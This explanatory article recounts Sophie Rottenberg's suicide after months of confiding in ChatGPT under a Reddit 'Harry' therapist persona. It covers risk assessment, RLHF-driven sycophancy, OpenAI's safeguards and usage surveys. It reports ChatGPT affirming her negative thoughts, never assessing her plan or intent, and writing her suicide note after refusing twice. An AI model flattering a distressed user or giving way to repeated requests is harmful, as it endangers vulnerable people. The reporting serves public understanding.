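# Sophie Rottenberg and the ChatGPT therapist called Harry

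## Suicide-risk care and ChatGPT before the autumn of 2024

Sophie Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. In July 2025 her family discovered that she had confided for months in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which she had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. The log of her conversations is nearly 1,800 pages long. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

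### How clinicians assess suicide risk

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or the intent to act. These thoughts range from a passing wish not to wake up to hours a day spent thinking about dying. Most people who have them never attempt suicide, so a clinician has to ask whether the person has worked out how and when (a plan), how far they want or expect to carry it out (intent), and whether what they would need is within reach (means). A person can have ideation without a plan, or a plan without much intent, and the combination matters more than any single answer. Clinicians weigh these answers against protective factors, such as close relationships, responsibility for a child or an animal, a religious objection to suicide, or a treatment the person still believes in.

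A risk assessment is a clinician's structured set of questions on these points. Clinicians using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common one, first ask whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought of killing themselves. If the person has thought of killing themselves, the clinician asks about method, intent and plan. Everyone is asked about past suicidal behavior. These assessments don't reliably predict who will die by suicide, but clinicians use them to decide how quickly to act and how closely to monitor the person. Responses range from another appointment the next week to an emergency evaluation the same day.

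A safety plan is a short written list that patient and clinician prepare together in advance of a crisis. It includes warning signs the patient has learned to recognize, ways to cope alone, people and places that offer distraction, people to ask for help, professional contacts, and steps to put means of suicide out of reach. Research links such plans to fewer later suicidal acts. The contacts often include the 988 line, which has operated since 2022. Counselors at local crisis centers answer calls, ask about suicide risk, and in rare cases send emergency services without the caller's agreement.

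Therapists generally keep what patients say private, but an American therapist may tell a relative, an emergency service or a hospital when a patient is in serious and imminent danger. Some states require the therapist to take protective steps, and the patient may be hospitalized against their will. Therapists usually explain this at the first session. Suicidal thoughts alone seldom meet the threshold, but patients may not know that, and fear of being hospitalized is one reason people don't disclose them. Rottenberg was seeing a human therapist. Her mother says in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that the therapist had no idea Rottenberg was suicidal.

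### How a general-purpose chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT, like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot and is not sold as health care. Companies design or sell companion chatbots for an ongoing personal relationship. A few developers make chatbots solely for mental health, with features such as breathing exercises or support between therapy sessions. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

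ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The starting text includes OpenAI's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. This loop has no built-in step for assessing the user. If a reply contains a question about suicidal intent, that is because training made such a question probable after that kind of text.

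A chatbot's model first learns to continue enormous amounts of text, and developers then tune it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose the better of two replies to the same message. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict a score for any reply. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Much of a chatbot's tone comes from this stage.

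So, quite possibly, does sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect in an idealized case, with unlimited rating data and perfect optimization. In that case the probability of a reply *y* to a message *x* after training follows the rule

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

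where π₀ is the probability before this stage, *r* is the reward, and β sets how heavily the penalty for drifting weighs. Take two replies that start out equally likely, one agreeing with the user and one questioning what the user wrote, and suppose that raters like agreement a little better, so that the first reply earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.1, training leaves the agreeing reply about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.05 the ratio is about 7.4. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) A mild taste among raters can become a strong habit in the model, even when the reward model has learned the raters' preferences correctly.

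How strongly people prefer validating replies is less certain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded the replies in three collections of human choices. The preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human ratings therefore seem to push toward agreement only in some kinds of conversation.

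Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots flatter because their business model depends on keeping people engaged. OpenAI rejects this premise, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." Studies of ratings cannot settle the dispute, since they measure raters' choices rather than a company's motives. It is also hard to say when agreement becomes harmful to a person in distress, because clinicians, too, begin by acknowledging what a patient feels. A reply is dangerous when it stops there or accepts a hopeless belief as fact.

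A persona prompt is a set of instructions that a user pastes into a chat to make the model play a given role. The instructions do not change the model itself, but they become part of the text from which it computes each later reply, which makes a therapist's phrasing more likely. They do not give the model a therapist's training or legal duties, or any knowledge of the user beyond what the user types. Rottenberg took her prompt, including the name Harry, from the discussion site Reddit, where NPR reports it was popular. According to GAO, users can also write prompts that make a chatbot less agreeable, but there is no universal way to turn off sycophancy.

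### The safeguards in ChatGPT by 2024

In August 2025, OpenAI published its fullest outline of the early safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT from harming users at risk. OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive, empathic language when someone said they wanted to hurt themselves. Such training makes the right reply very probable but does not guarantee it.

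According to the same outline, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, and in the United States to the 988 hotline. The company did not say when this measure began, but NPR reported that ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg. NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the hotline.

A further layer consisted of classifiers, separate models that label messages or conversations, for example as showing suicidal intent. By August 2025 OpenAI was automatically blocking replies that its classifiers marked as contrary to the safety training. The company also offered a classifier to outside developers for use in their own products, which gives some idea of what the technology could do in 2024 but is not a test of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes this classifier, which was built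 on GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and flags text and images in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports a score of 0.826 for detecting intent to self-harm and 0.673 for detecting instructions on how to do it, on a measure where 1 would mean catching every case without a false alarm.

ChatGPT had no way to bring in another person, such as a relative, counselor or emergency service, when a user was suicidal. In August 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations to human reviewers when users planned to harm others. It was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy, and was still exploring whether ChatGPT might contact someone the user had chosen. A therapist who judged a patient to be in imminent danger could call for help, but ChatGPT's safeguards could change only what appeared on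 the screen, so the user had to make any call.

### Why people confide in chatbots, and how many do

Wright told NPR that people who feel they are a burden to others cannot turn to them for help. A chatbot is free, answers at any hour and does not judge. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the nonprofit health policy organization KFF, found similar reasons among people who had consulted AI about any health matter. Of these, 65% named quick information or support as a major reason, and 36% said they were more comfortable looking things up privately. Another 19% named the cost of seeing a professional, and 18% named the lack of a regular doctor or an appointment. Among users under 30, 29% named cost and 38% named the lack of a doctor or appointment.

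In *Survey Shows Widespread Use of Apps and Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Kwon, Draper and colleagues, 2026), the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, published a survey that asked specifically about mental health but covered digital tools of every kind. According to TechTarget's *Comfort, affordability top drivers of digital mental health tool use*, 68% of respondents felt more comfortable with a digital tool than speaking with someone in person and 53% found it more affordable, while only 7% had turned to one because they could not find a therapist. On these figures, people seem to use digital tools more out of preference than because therapists are scarce. The privacy that people value is partly an impression, because a chat with ChatGPT does not have the legal protection of a therapy session. Among people who had given an AI tool their medical information, 65%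 told KFF that they worried about the privacy of that information.

Estimates of how many people do this depend heavily on the question asked. Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools* reports the main result of the Bipartisan Policy Center survey, which NPR also cites. NPR's other source is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adolescents and young adults published in *JAMA Pediatrics*. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had the largest sample.

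| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice when "feeling sad, angry, nervous, or stressed" | 19.2% |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, in Becker's Behavioral Health | 1,000 registered voters, December 2025 | Ever using a "self-guided online or digital tool" for mental health | about 30% |
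| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 adults, February to March 2026 | Using AI for mental health information in the past year | 16% |

Of the 30%, only 46% had used a general-purpose chatbot, according to TechTarget, or roughly 14% of everyone in the survey. Pew and KFF ran their surveys at almost the same time, but their figures differ by six points, probably because someone who looks up the symptoms of depression has sought information but not emotional support. Pew's 10% is a share of all adults, half of whom don't use chatbots. Among chatbot users, the figure is 20%.

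Other studies report much higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites estimates of 24% to 47% for general adult samples. The highest comes from a sample of only 393 people, but two American samples of about 1,800 people each gave 24% and 35%. In Britain, polling for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* put use at 64% among people aged 25 to 34. Pew's survey, the largest, gives the lowest figure. Together, these surveys of adults suggest that roughly a tenth to a half have tried using chatbots for mental health support.

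There is less evidence for the period just before Rottenberg's conversations. In early 2024, one of the studies in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 5% of 428 American students had sought mental health support from AI chatbots. A 2024 survey by McBain's team, with slightly different wording, put the share at 13.1% among adolescents and young adults, so the practice was already fairly common and growing fast. Only a small part of it concerns suicide; OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

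People who have access to care also turn to chatbots. In the 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. Of those who had asked, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers caution that this rating may reflect flattery by the chatbots as much as the quality of the advice. Among the same group, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult.

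## What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT and what she told people, October 2024 to February 2025

Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, published the first account of the ChatGPT log in her New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Most of what the public knows about these months comes from that essay and her later interviews. She also gave the log to NPR. Nobody has published it, so other readers have only the passages that she or reporters chose. Accounts also differ on its length. NPR put it at nearly 1,800 pages. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, which reported on an essay Reiley wrote for Vanity Fair in October 2026, mentioned hundreds of pages of conversations with Harry, perhaps counting only the therapy conversations.

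Reiley estimates that her daughter sent thousands of messages. None of them is dated, according to *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), an interview with Reiley in the British newspaper The Times. The months that accounts give for particular messages are therefore estimates, probably based on what the messages mention. Reiley is also the source for what Rottenberg's father, best friend and human therapist knew. Neither she nor the reporters have said which version of the model produced the replies.

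### The job search and the first conversations with Harry

Rottenberg left her job in Washington in May 2024, according to *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026), the radio version of NPR's report. She climbed Kilimanjaro in June, took a month-long yoga course in Thailand and toured American national parks. She had no history of mental illness. When she came back, finding work in health policy was harder than she had expected. Reiley told The Times that employers were pausing hiring until they knew who had won the presidential election.

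She already used ChatGPT for small things, such as asking how to sweeten a kale smoothie, word a work email and train for the climb. During the job search she had it edit her résumé and cover letters. NPR found that she mostly used it more or less as a personal assistant, so the length of the log is a poor guide to how much she confided in it. Reiley told Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, that Sophie's questions gradually shifted from recipes and fitness to self-help and life coaching, and then to what was wrong with her.

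The Times estimated that Rottenberg pasted the persona prompt from Reddit into ChatGPT around October 2024. The prompt told ChatGPT to act as an exceptionally able therapist and, as Reiley paraphrased it for RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, to keep what Rottenberg said confidential. ChatGPT introduced itself as Harry, her personal therapist, and asked what it should call her. Reiley wrote in her essay that her daughter was not in love with Harry and that the relationship was practical.

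The instruction about confidentiality had no technical effect, since ChatGPT could not have contacted anyone anyway. It may still have mattered to Rottenberg. Reiley told RNZ that this kind of prompt encourages people to share dark thoughts, because the chatbot has no professional duty to act on them.

In one of the earliest requests that NPR quotes, Rottenberg asked ChatGPT for a morning routine. She wrote that she wanted to wake up "feeling emotionally regulated" and to build daily habits. She wanted the routine to include meditation, journaling, morning light, a large amount of water, and a cold plunge or sauna. ChatGPT gave her a three-point plan with a few options under each point, and advised her to choose one or two practices and do them every morning. Chatterjee calls its advice on anxiety reasonable and the steps evidence-based.

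In mid-October Rottenberg met her mother in California, at a surprise birthday party for a family friend. Late that night she told Reiley that she was anxious and sleeping badly. Reiley put this down to the job search, because her daughter had been a little overconfident about how quickly she would find work. Rottenberg ran the party games for the rest of the weekend, and Reiley recalls that nobody could have told anything was wrong. According to The Times, Rottenberg was already describing her feelings to Harry, and Reiley says the replies affirmed her negative thoughts instead of questioning them.

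Rottenberg then began to lose hair and muscle. Sy, Fecteau and Bloom add in a PBS report, *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*, that she had strange tingling sensations. Blood tests found hormonal imbalances. In the month before Thanksgiving, her parents kept in closer touch with her and connected her with doctors. They could not tell whether depression was disturbing her hormones or a hormonal disorder was causing both the low mood and the physical symptoms. Reiley told Hepburn that they had wondered about a pituitary tumor or an adrenal problem. They were still looking for a diagnosis when she died.

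Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist at Cornell University who studies depression and has had it himself. Reiley recalls that he was hopeful, because he thought they had caught the problem early and could deal with it if it was depression. The parents were paying close attention and knew a good deal about depression, but they had a plausible explanation for each thing they saw, first unemployment and then an illness that doctors were investigating.

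Rottenberg took the same health problems to ChatGPT. According to NPR, over the fall and winter she asked about psychiatric drugs, sleep medications and supplements, including when and how to take them, what doses Harry recommended, and whether any of them might interact. When Reiley first read these exchanges, she felt "blind rage" that ChatGPT had replied as if it were a qualified health professional, although she accepts that her daughter had asked for the advice. NPR quotes none of the answers, so it is unclear whether the doses were right, whether ChatGPT told Rottenberg to check with a doctor, and whether she took anything on its advice. It is also unclear whether her doctors knew that she was getting medication advice from ChatGPT.

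### Suicidal thoughts and the message of early November

Probably that fall, Rottenberg wrote to Harry that she intermittently had suicidal thoughts. She said that she wanted to get better and that the thoughts were getting in the way of her commitment to healing, and she asked what she should do. This reads like a first disclosure, but the published passages are undated and too few to be sure.

ChatGPT began by praising her bravery in sharing this and telling her that suicidal thoughts "can feel overwhelming and isolating" but did not define her capacity to heal. It then listed six steps. The first was to seek professional support from a therapist or counselor and, if depression or anxiety felt unmanageable, from a psychiatrist or doctor who could advise on medication. The second was to make a safety plan by noting what set off the thoughts, listing ways of coping such as breathing exercises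 or journaling, and writing down the numbers of trusted friends, relatives or a crisis line. It gave 988 as the number to call. Elsewhere in the list, it suggested that she reframe her thoughts. According to The New York Times, Harry also advised her at some point to limit her access to things she might use to harm herself.

ChatGPT's advice included much of what a clinician would put in a safety plan. But a clinician goes through the plan with the patient, asks which friend they would contact and at what number, and can see whether the patient is merely going along with it. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg headings to fill in alone, and no account indicates that she did. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points," as she told NPR.

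The reply also did not assess Rottenberg's risk. In the passages that NPR and The New York Times printed, ChatGPT did not ask her about plan, intent or means. Reiley says that it never assessed her risk, and a psychologist who later read the log for NPR also criticized it for failing to explore her suicidal thoughts. Judged by this one message, the omission might seem minor, since Rottenberg had described intermittent thoughts and a wish to recover.

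In her next published message on the subject, around early November by Reiley's estimate, Rottenberg told Harry that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but that she really did not want to because of what it would do to her family. In clinical terms, she had gone from suicidal ideation to a stated intention with a time attached, but she had also named a protective factor, her family. A therapist would have had obvious reason to ask about both the plan and her family.

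ChatGPT urged Rottenberg to reach out to someone, "right now, if you can." It told her that she did not have to face the pain alone, that people valued her and that her life had worth even if she could not feel it. It ended by asking how it could keep supporting her. The passage in The New York Times contains no hotline number and no question about the plan, though Reiley may have shortened the reply for her essay. The reply is more urgent than the six-step answer. But ChatGPT was urging her to reach out to people, which she was avoiding, and then offered its own support as an alternative.

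Reiley gave RNZ what may be a fuller version of this message. She said her daughter would write that she had a good life, a loving family, very good friends, financial security and good physical health, but that she was going to take her own life after Thanksgiving. Reiley thought a real therapist would have stopped at the contradiction and asked what felt so broken. She introduced the message as the kind of thing her daughter wrote, so the wording is Reiley's and may combine several messages. The mention of good physical health also doesn't quite fit the medical history from that fall, when Rottenberg's health was far from good.

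Rottenberg spent Thanksgiving, November 28, with her parents, roughly three weeks after the message. Her condition had worsened by then, and Reiley says her daughter used the word "depression" for the first time. Rottenberg did not mention a plan. None of the published passages shows ChatGPT bringing up the date again as it approached or after it had passed, but so little of the log is available that this may only reflect what Reiley and the reporters selected.

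Rottenberg also told Harry that she was seeing a therapist but was not being truthful with her. She wrote, "I haven't opened up about my suicidal ideation to anyone," and added that she did not plan to. This message is the best evidence for Reiley's statement that the therapist did not know about her suicidal thoughts, because Rottenberg wrote it herself at the time and had no apparent reason to mislead a chatbot. She had also given ChatGPT reason to expect that one of its standard recommendations, to talk to a therapist, would not work unless something changed in those sessions.

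It is less clear why she kept this from the therapist. Reiley suggests in her essay that her daughter may have feared hospitalization, possibly against her will, and that talking to a chatbot had fewer consequences. She emphasized shame when she spoke to NPR, saying that her daughter had always been successful and took falling apart as evidence of failure. She told Hepburn that her daughter believed she had been given everything, had spoiled it through her own greed and had disappointed people. Rottenberg herself wrote in the November message about the harm her death would do to her family. These motives are compatible, but only the concern for her family appears in her own published words.

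Most of the other exchanges Reiley has published are about bad days. When Rottenberg wrote that she felt terrible, ChatGPT said it was sorry and asked what was weighing on her and how her body and mind felt. When she wrote that she could not get out of an "anxiety spiral," it replied that it knew how exhausting this could be and suggested that they slow down and take a small step together. At various times it recommended light, water, exercise, nourishing food, meditation, gratitude lists and journaling, and it explained alternate nostril breathing at some length. Reiley concedes that some of these tips may have helped, but she told The Times that gratitude journaling is not an adequate response to someone who has said she plans to kill herself.

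Reiley also objects to ChatGPT telling her daughter, more than once, that she was brave for sharing her feelings. In her interview with Hepburn, Reiley says it took no bravery for Rottenberg to tell a machine what she could not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend. The wording probably comes from ordinary supportive practice, in which a listener thanks a person for disclosing something painful. A human listener who says this now knows the secret, whereas ChatGPT praised Rottenberg for a disclosure that no person had heard.

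The accounts conflict over whether ChatGPT directed Rottenberg to professional help. The Times and Scripps News both report that the persona prompt told ChatGPT not to refer her to outside professionals, and Scripps News concludes that it appears to have complied. It cannot have complied every time, because The New York Times and NPR both quote a reply that puts professional help first, and NPR's longer version includes the 988 number. RTÉ's *Behind the Story* also notes, from its interview with Reiley, that the chatbot made some suggestions to seek help.

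There are a few ways to reconcile the reports. OpenAI's safety training may have outweighed the prompt in this reply. Or Rottenberg may have written the message in a chat where she had not pasted the prompt, although The New York Times labels the speaker as Harry. The word "refer" is also ambiguous. Reiley complained to The Times that Harry could not refer her daughter to a professional, and added that chatbots have no mechanism for alerting the authorities. If she meant a referral like a doctor's, in which somebody else learns about the patient, she was correct with or without the prompt. The prompt may still have made recommendations rarer. Testing that would take the full log and comparable conversations without the prompt.

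### The December crisis and the return home

At the beginning of December, Rottenberg found a fully remote job in health care. She was excited about meeting her new colleagues at the Christmas party, but then learned that it would be on Zoom. According to The Times, living alone made her feel more isolated, and her conversations with Harry were growing darker.

Her parents persuaded her to come home early for Christmas, on December 14. That evening she resigned from her job by email, then called and told them she was suicidal. They drove to get her and spent the journey home asking what had happened. Reiley told The Times that they realized only then that something was seriously wrong with their daughter's mental health.

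The accounts of that call differ on how close she was to suicide. According to The Times, she told her parents that she was about to take her own life. Reiley told Hepburn that her daughter had considered it but described it as a passing thought and said everything was now fine. According to the essay, Rottenberg described "a riptide of dark feelings" but assured her parents that they did not have to worry. She may have said all of this that night, first telling them about the danger and then playing it down when she heard how frightened they were.

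For the last seven weeks of Rottenberg's life, her parents knew that she had been suicidal on at least one night. Reiley wrote this in her first published account, and said her daughter had broken a "pact with Harry" by telling them. But Scripps News opens its report by stating that neither Rottenberg's therapist nor her friends and family knew she was considering suicide, and that the only warning went to Harry. According to NPR's headline, she told no one about her agony except ChatGPT.

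Rottenberg kept from her parents how long her suicidal thoughts had lasted and how far they had gone. Reiley was careful on this point when she told The Times that the family had no inkling of an "ongoing" struggle with suicidal ideation, and NPR that her daughter had not revealed "the magnitude of what was going on." She went further with Scripps News, saying that no one at any point thought her daughter was at risk of self-harm, because "She told us she was not." That seems too strong for the night of December 14, but it fits the weeks afterward, when Rottenberg convinced her parents that the episode was over and that she was committed to living.

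| What she disclosed | When she told ChatGPT | When her parents learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Fall 2024 | Mid-October 2024 |
| Suicidal thoughts | By early November 2024 | December 14, 2024, as a crisis that had passed |
| An intention to die after Thanksgiving | Around early November 2024 | July 2025, from the log |
| That she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist | Undated | July 2025, from the log |

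A parent who had read the November message would have known, when the December call came, that Sophie had been thinking about suicide for at least five weeks and had already set a time. Without it, a parent could believe that the call was about one terrible night that had come from nowhere and passed.

It is harder to establish what the therapist knew after December 14, partly because Rottenberg may have had more than one. The Times describes her as seeing a therapist while she was apparently still living alone. NPR says her father helped her find a local therapist in connection with her move to her parents' house in Ithaca, New York, and Reiley's essay refers to "therapists" in the plural. Reiley said the therapist had no idea her daughter was suicidal, but the accounts do not establish which therapist she meant. If she meant the Ithaca therapist, and that therapist started after the December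 crisis, her statement would mean that the therapist never learned of the crisis. If she meant an earlier therapist, the statement would be less surprising.

The accounts also disagree about when Rottenberg moved home. NPR writes that she moved in with her parents when her mental health began to unravel in the fall of 2024. Chatterjee's broadcast puts the move right after Thanksgiving. Scripps News says she came home at the end of the year for the holidays, and The Times says she lived alone until her parents fetched her in mid-December. The Times gives the most detailed sequence and ties it to a dated event, which Reiley confirmed to Hepburn, so its version is probably right. The others may have merged the Thanksgiving visit with the later move.

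The date affects how much her parents could have seen. In The Times' chronology, they lived with her for 52 days, all after she had told them about the crisis. She was in another city during the weeks when she first wrote to Harry about suicide, and they depended on phone calls and visits. If NPR's version is correct, she wrote some of those messages in their house.

In Ithaca she seemed to improve. She volunteered at a soup kitchen and started an acting class. The family got a Bernedoodle puppy, hoping that looking after it would bring her some joy, and she asked ChatGPT to suggest names. Her mornings were slow. When Reiley and her husband went in to cuddle her, they could see that she had been on her phone for a while. "It didn't occur to me that there were hours being spent on chat," Reiley told NPR.

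Her parents asked her to list small things she would do for herself each day, such as drinking a big glass of water in the morning and getting sunlight on her face, thinking that these would add up. She came back with what Reiley calls a "beautiful list," sensible and well thought out. Her parents took it as a sign that she had done the work and was thinking clearly. They later learned from the log that ChatGPT had generated it. Reiley believes the list kept them from recognizing how severe the crisis was. She told Sy and colleagues that her daughter had used ChatGPT "almost like an Instagram filter" to look more put together than she was.

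However, the list was probably not foreign to her. The routine she had asked Harry for in the fall already included water and morning light, so ChatGPT may have been arranging ideas that she and her parents both had, though it added order and polish. Reiley had blamed ChatGPT's tidy bulleted format for making its advice easy for her daughter to ignore, but this tidy list persuaded two attentive parents, one of them a depression researcher, that she was getting better. They had reason to trust it as a sign, because until recently a careful piece of writing from someone with depression was fair evidence that the person had concentrated long enough to produce it.

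### ChatGPT's part in the note

Rottenberg died on February 4, 2025, while her parents were at work. She had arranged to pick up her mother that day to go to the library. When she did not answer her phone, her father went home and found a note for her parents and another for her best friend. Her parents felt from the first reading that their note did not sound like her. The ChatGPT log showed why, but Reiley and the reporters have described ChatGPT's part in the note differently.

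Reiley wrote in her essay that her daughter had asked Harry to "improve" the note so that it would hurt her parents less. She told The Times that her daughter had taken "a bunch of her own thoughts," which were much more like her, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them. She described the starting material to RTÉ as a stream of consciousness. Sy and colleagues say that ChatGPT helped write the note, and Giacomazzo, drawing on Reiley's most recent essay, says that it helped edit it. NPR instead reported that Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note, that it refused twice, and that on the third request it wrote the one she left for her parents.

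The versions can all be true. Rottenberg could have asked ChatGPT for a note, been refused twice, and then pasted in her own draft and asked ChatGPT to rework it. Or she could have supplied her draft from the start. Reiley has said consistently for more than a year that ChatGPT rewrote the note. Only NPR, which had the log, has reported the refusals, but nothing in Reiley's account rules them out. Either way, much of the wording that Rottenberg's parents found on February 4 came from ChatGPT.

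How she phrased the three requests affects how to judge the safeguard and what would fix it. If she asked for the same thing each time, ChatGPT detected the danger twice and failed the third time, which would fit OpenAI's later admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The remedy would be a refusal that holds when the request is repeated. If the third request was for help revising a letter to her family, the model may have failed to identify the letter as a suicide note, and the remedy would be a system that can do so even when the user does not call it one.

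The public accounts do not establish how much time separated the requests, whether Rottenberg made them in a single chat, whether ChatGPT offered a crisis line when it refused, or whether she used ChatGPT for the note to her best friend.

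## The family finds the log and asks whether ChatGPT isolated her, July and August 2025

For five months after Rottenberg's death, her parents and her best friend searched her journals, voice memos, texts and sent email for an explanation, but none of them thought of ChatGPT. Reiley told Hepburn that hundreds of people had called her daughter the last person they would have expected to die by suicide. She told RNZ that Sophie was an open book to everyone, and that the idea of her confiding in an AI "seemed absurd."

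One weekend in July 2025, the friend joined Reiley and her husband in Ithaca for a camping trip and asked to look at the laptop one last time. She spent about an hour on it and found the ChatGPT log. Reiley told The Times that when the friend came back, she could tell the friend had found something. Reiley said she was shocked and felt like an idiot.

### The essay of August 18 and its reception

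Reiley had been a journalist for three decades, mostly writing about food. That July she began looking into how the technology might have failed her daughter, and The New York Times published her essay on August 18. She mainly asked whether Harry should have reported the danger to someone who could intervene, as professional rules require of most therapists. She saw that such reporting conflicts with people's freedom to make decisions about their own lives, and she did not resolve the conflict. She also asked whether a chatbot could withhold further advice until the user completed a safety plan.

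She also argued that a chatbot that puts the user's short-term satisfaction ahead of the truth can isolate people and confirm what they already believe. She granted that some users surely benefit and that Harry "said many of the right things." An OpenAI spokeswoman told her that the company was developing automated tools to detect and respond to users in distress.

Reiley did not accuse the company of causing the death. "Harry didn't kill Sophie," she wrote, "but A.I. catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst." She wrote that ChatGPT had helped her daughter build a "black box" that kept the people around Sophie from seeing how severe her distress was.

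Broadcasters and newspapers in several countries interviewed Reiley over the following months, and people with similar stories wrote to her. One said that ChatGPT had given her husband information about how to end his life. Another had a partner who used it 15 hours a day and had pulled away from the family. Reiley told The Times that she did not blame AI for her daughter's death and did not intend to sue, but she said that a product that may harm millions of vulnerable users is faulty.

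Some of the coverage linked the death to the chatbot more closely than Sophie's mother had in her essay. Tangermann summarized the essay for the technology site Futurism under the headline *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist*. The order of events is right, but someone who reads only the headline will probably think that talking to the chatbot caused her death.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms that people attribute to AI systems, lists the case as entry 1190, *Family Reportedly Discovers ChatGPT Logs Detailing Suicidal Ideation Prior to Daughter's Death*. Its editor dated the incident August 18, 2025, because that was when the essay first made ChatGPT's part in the case public, so monthly counts of the database's incidents place a February death in August. The entry uses two reports, the essay and the interview in The Times, and both depend on Reiley.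 It describes ChatGPT's advice as "supportive but non-escalatory" and lists Rottenberg, her parents and several broad groups of vulnerable users as allegedly harmed.

Software, not an editor, put the case in the risk category "overreliance and unsafe use" and marked AI as the main cause of the risk. These labels help researchers find similar cases, but they aren't based on an investigation into the death, and they are blunter than anything Reiley wrote.

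### What Reiley claims and what she concedes

In late October 2025, Reiley told Scripps News that "we won't and can't know" whether her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not confided in ChatGPT. By the summer of 2026 she was more definite. She told NPR that without the regular use of ChatGPT, more of what her daughter was feeling would likely have come out with "real people," and that Sophie might not have died. Chatterjee reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. NPR's written version reports that she believes the chatbot "prevented" her daughter from opening up, which is a stronger claim than the words it quotes from her.

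These statements are consistent, since a person can think something is likely and still accept that nobody can establish it. But the claim that it is likely needs support from outside the case.

Reiley claims that ChatGPT helped her daughter look well and that it relieved the pressure to tell anyone. The first part is documented in the log, where ChatGPT generated the list of daily habits that reassured Sophie's parents in the last weeks. On the second, Reiley told Hepburn that Sophie used ChatGPT as a "release valve" so that she could keep her secret. No log could show this, because it concerns conversations with people that never took place.

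In the published replies, ChatGPT never told Rottenberg to avoid people, and it sometimes urged her to contact them. If it isolated her, it was probably because she found it easier to confide in than people. She was not completely isolated, since she called her parents in December and told them she was suicidal. By then she had been writing to Harry about suicide for at least five weeks. This could mean that ChatGPT kept her from telling them until she was in acute danger, or that it had no such effect.

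### How often people hide suicidal thoughts

Many people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) cites an earlier survey of 547 therapy clients by Blanchard and the psychologist Barry Farber. In that survey, 31% said they had at some time lied to their therapist about suicidal thoughts, and 10% said they had lied about past attempts. The share among clients who had thought of suicide must be higher than 31%, because that figure includes any who never had.

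Blanchard then asked 107 people who had hidden such thoughts why they did it. Nearly three-quarters named practical consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half of those who answered a further question said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced. Men and minorities were underrepresented, and Blanchard could not tell how many of the 107 had been in serious danger.

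*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), a later article that appears to come from the same research, adds that clients expected to be hospitalized even for mild suicidal thoughts. Some people don't know the reporting rules. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student at an out-of-state university described holding back from a new counselor because they weren't sure of the local reporting laws.

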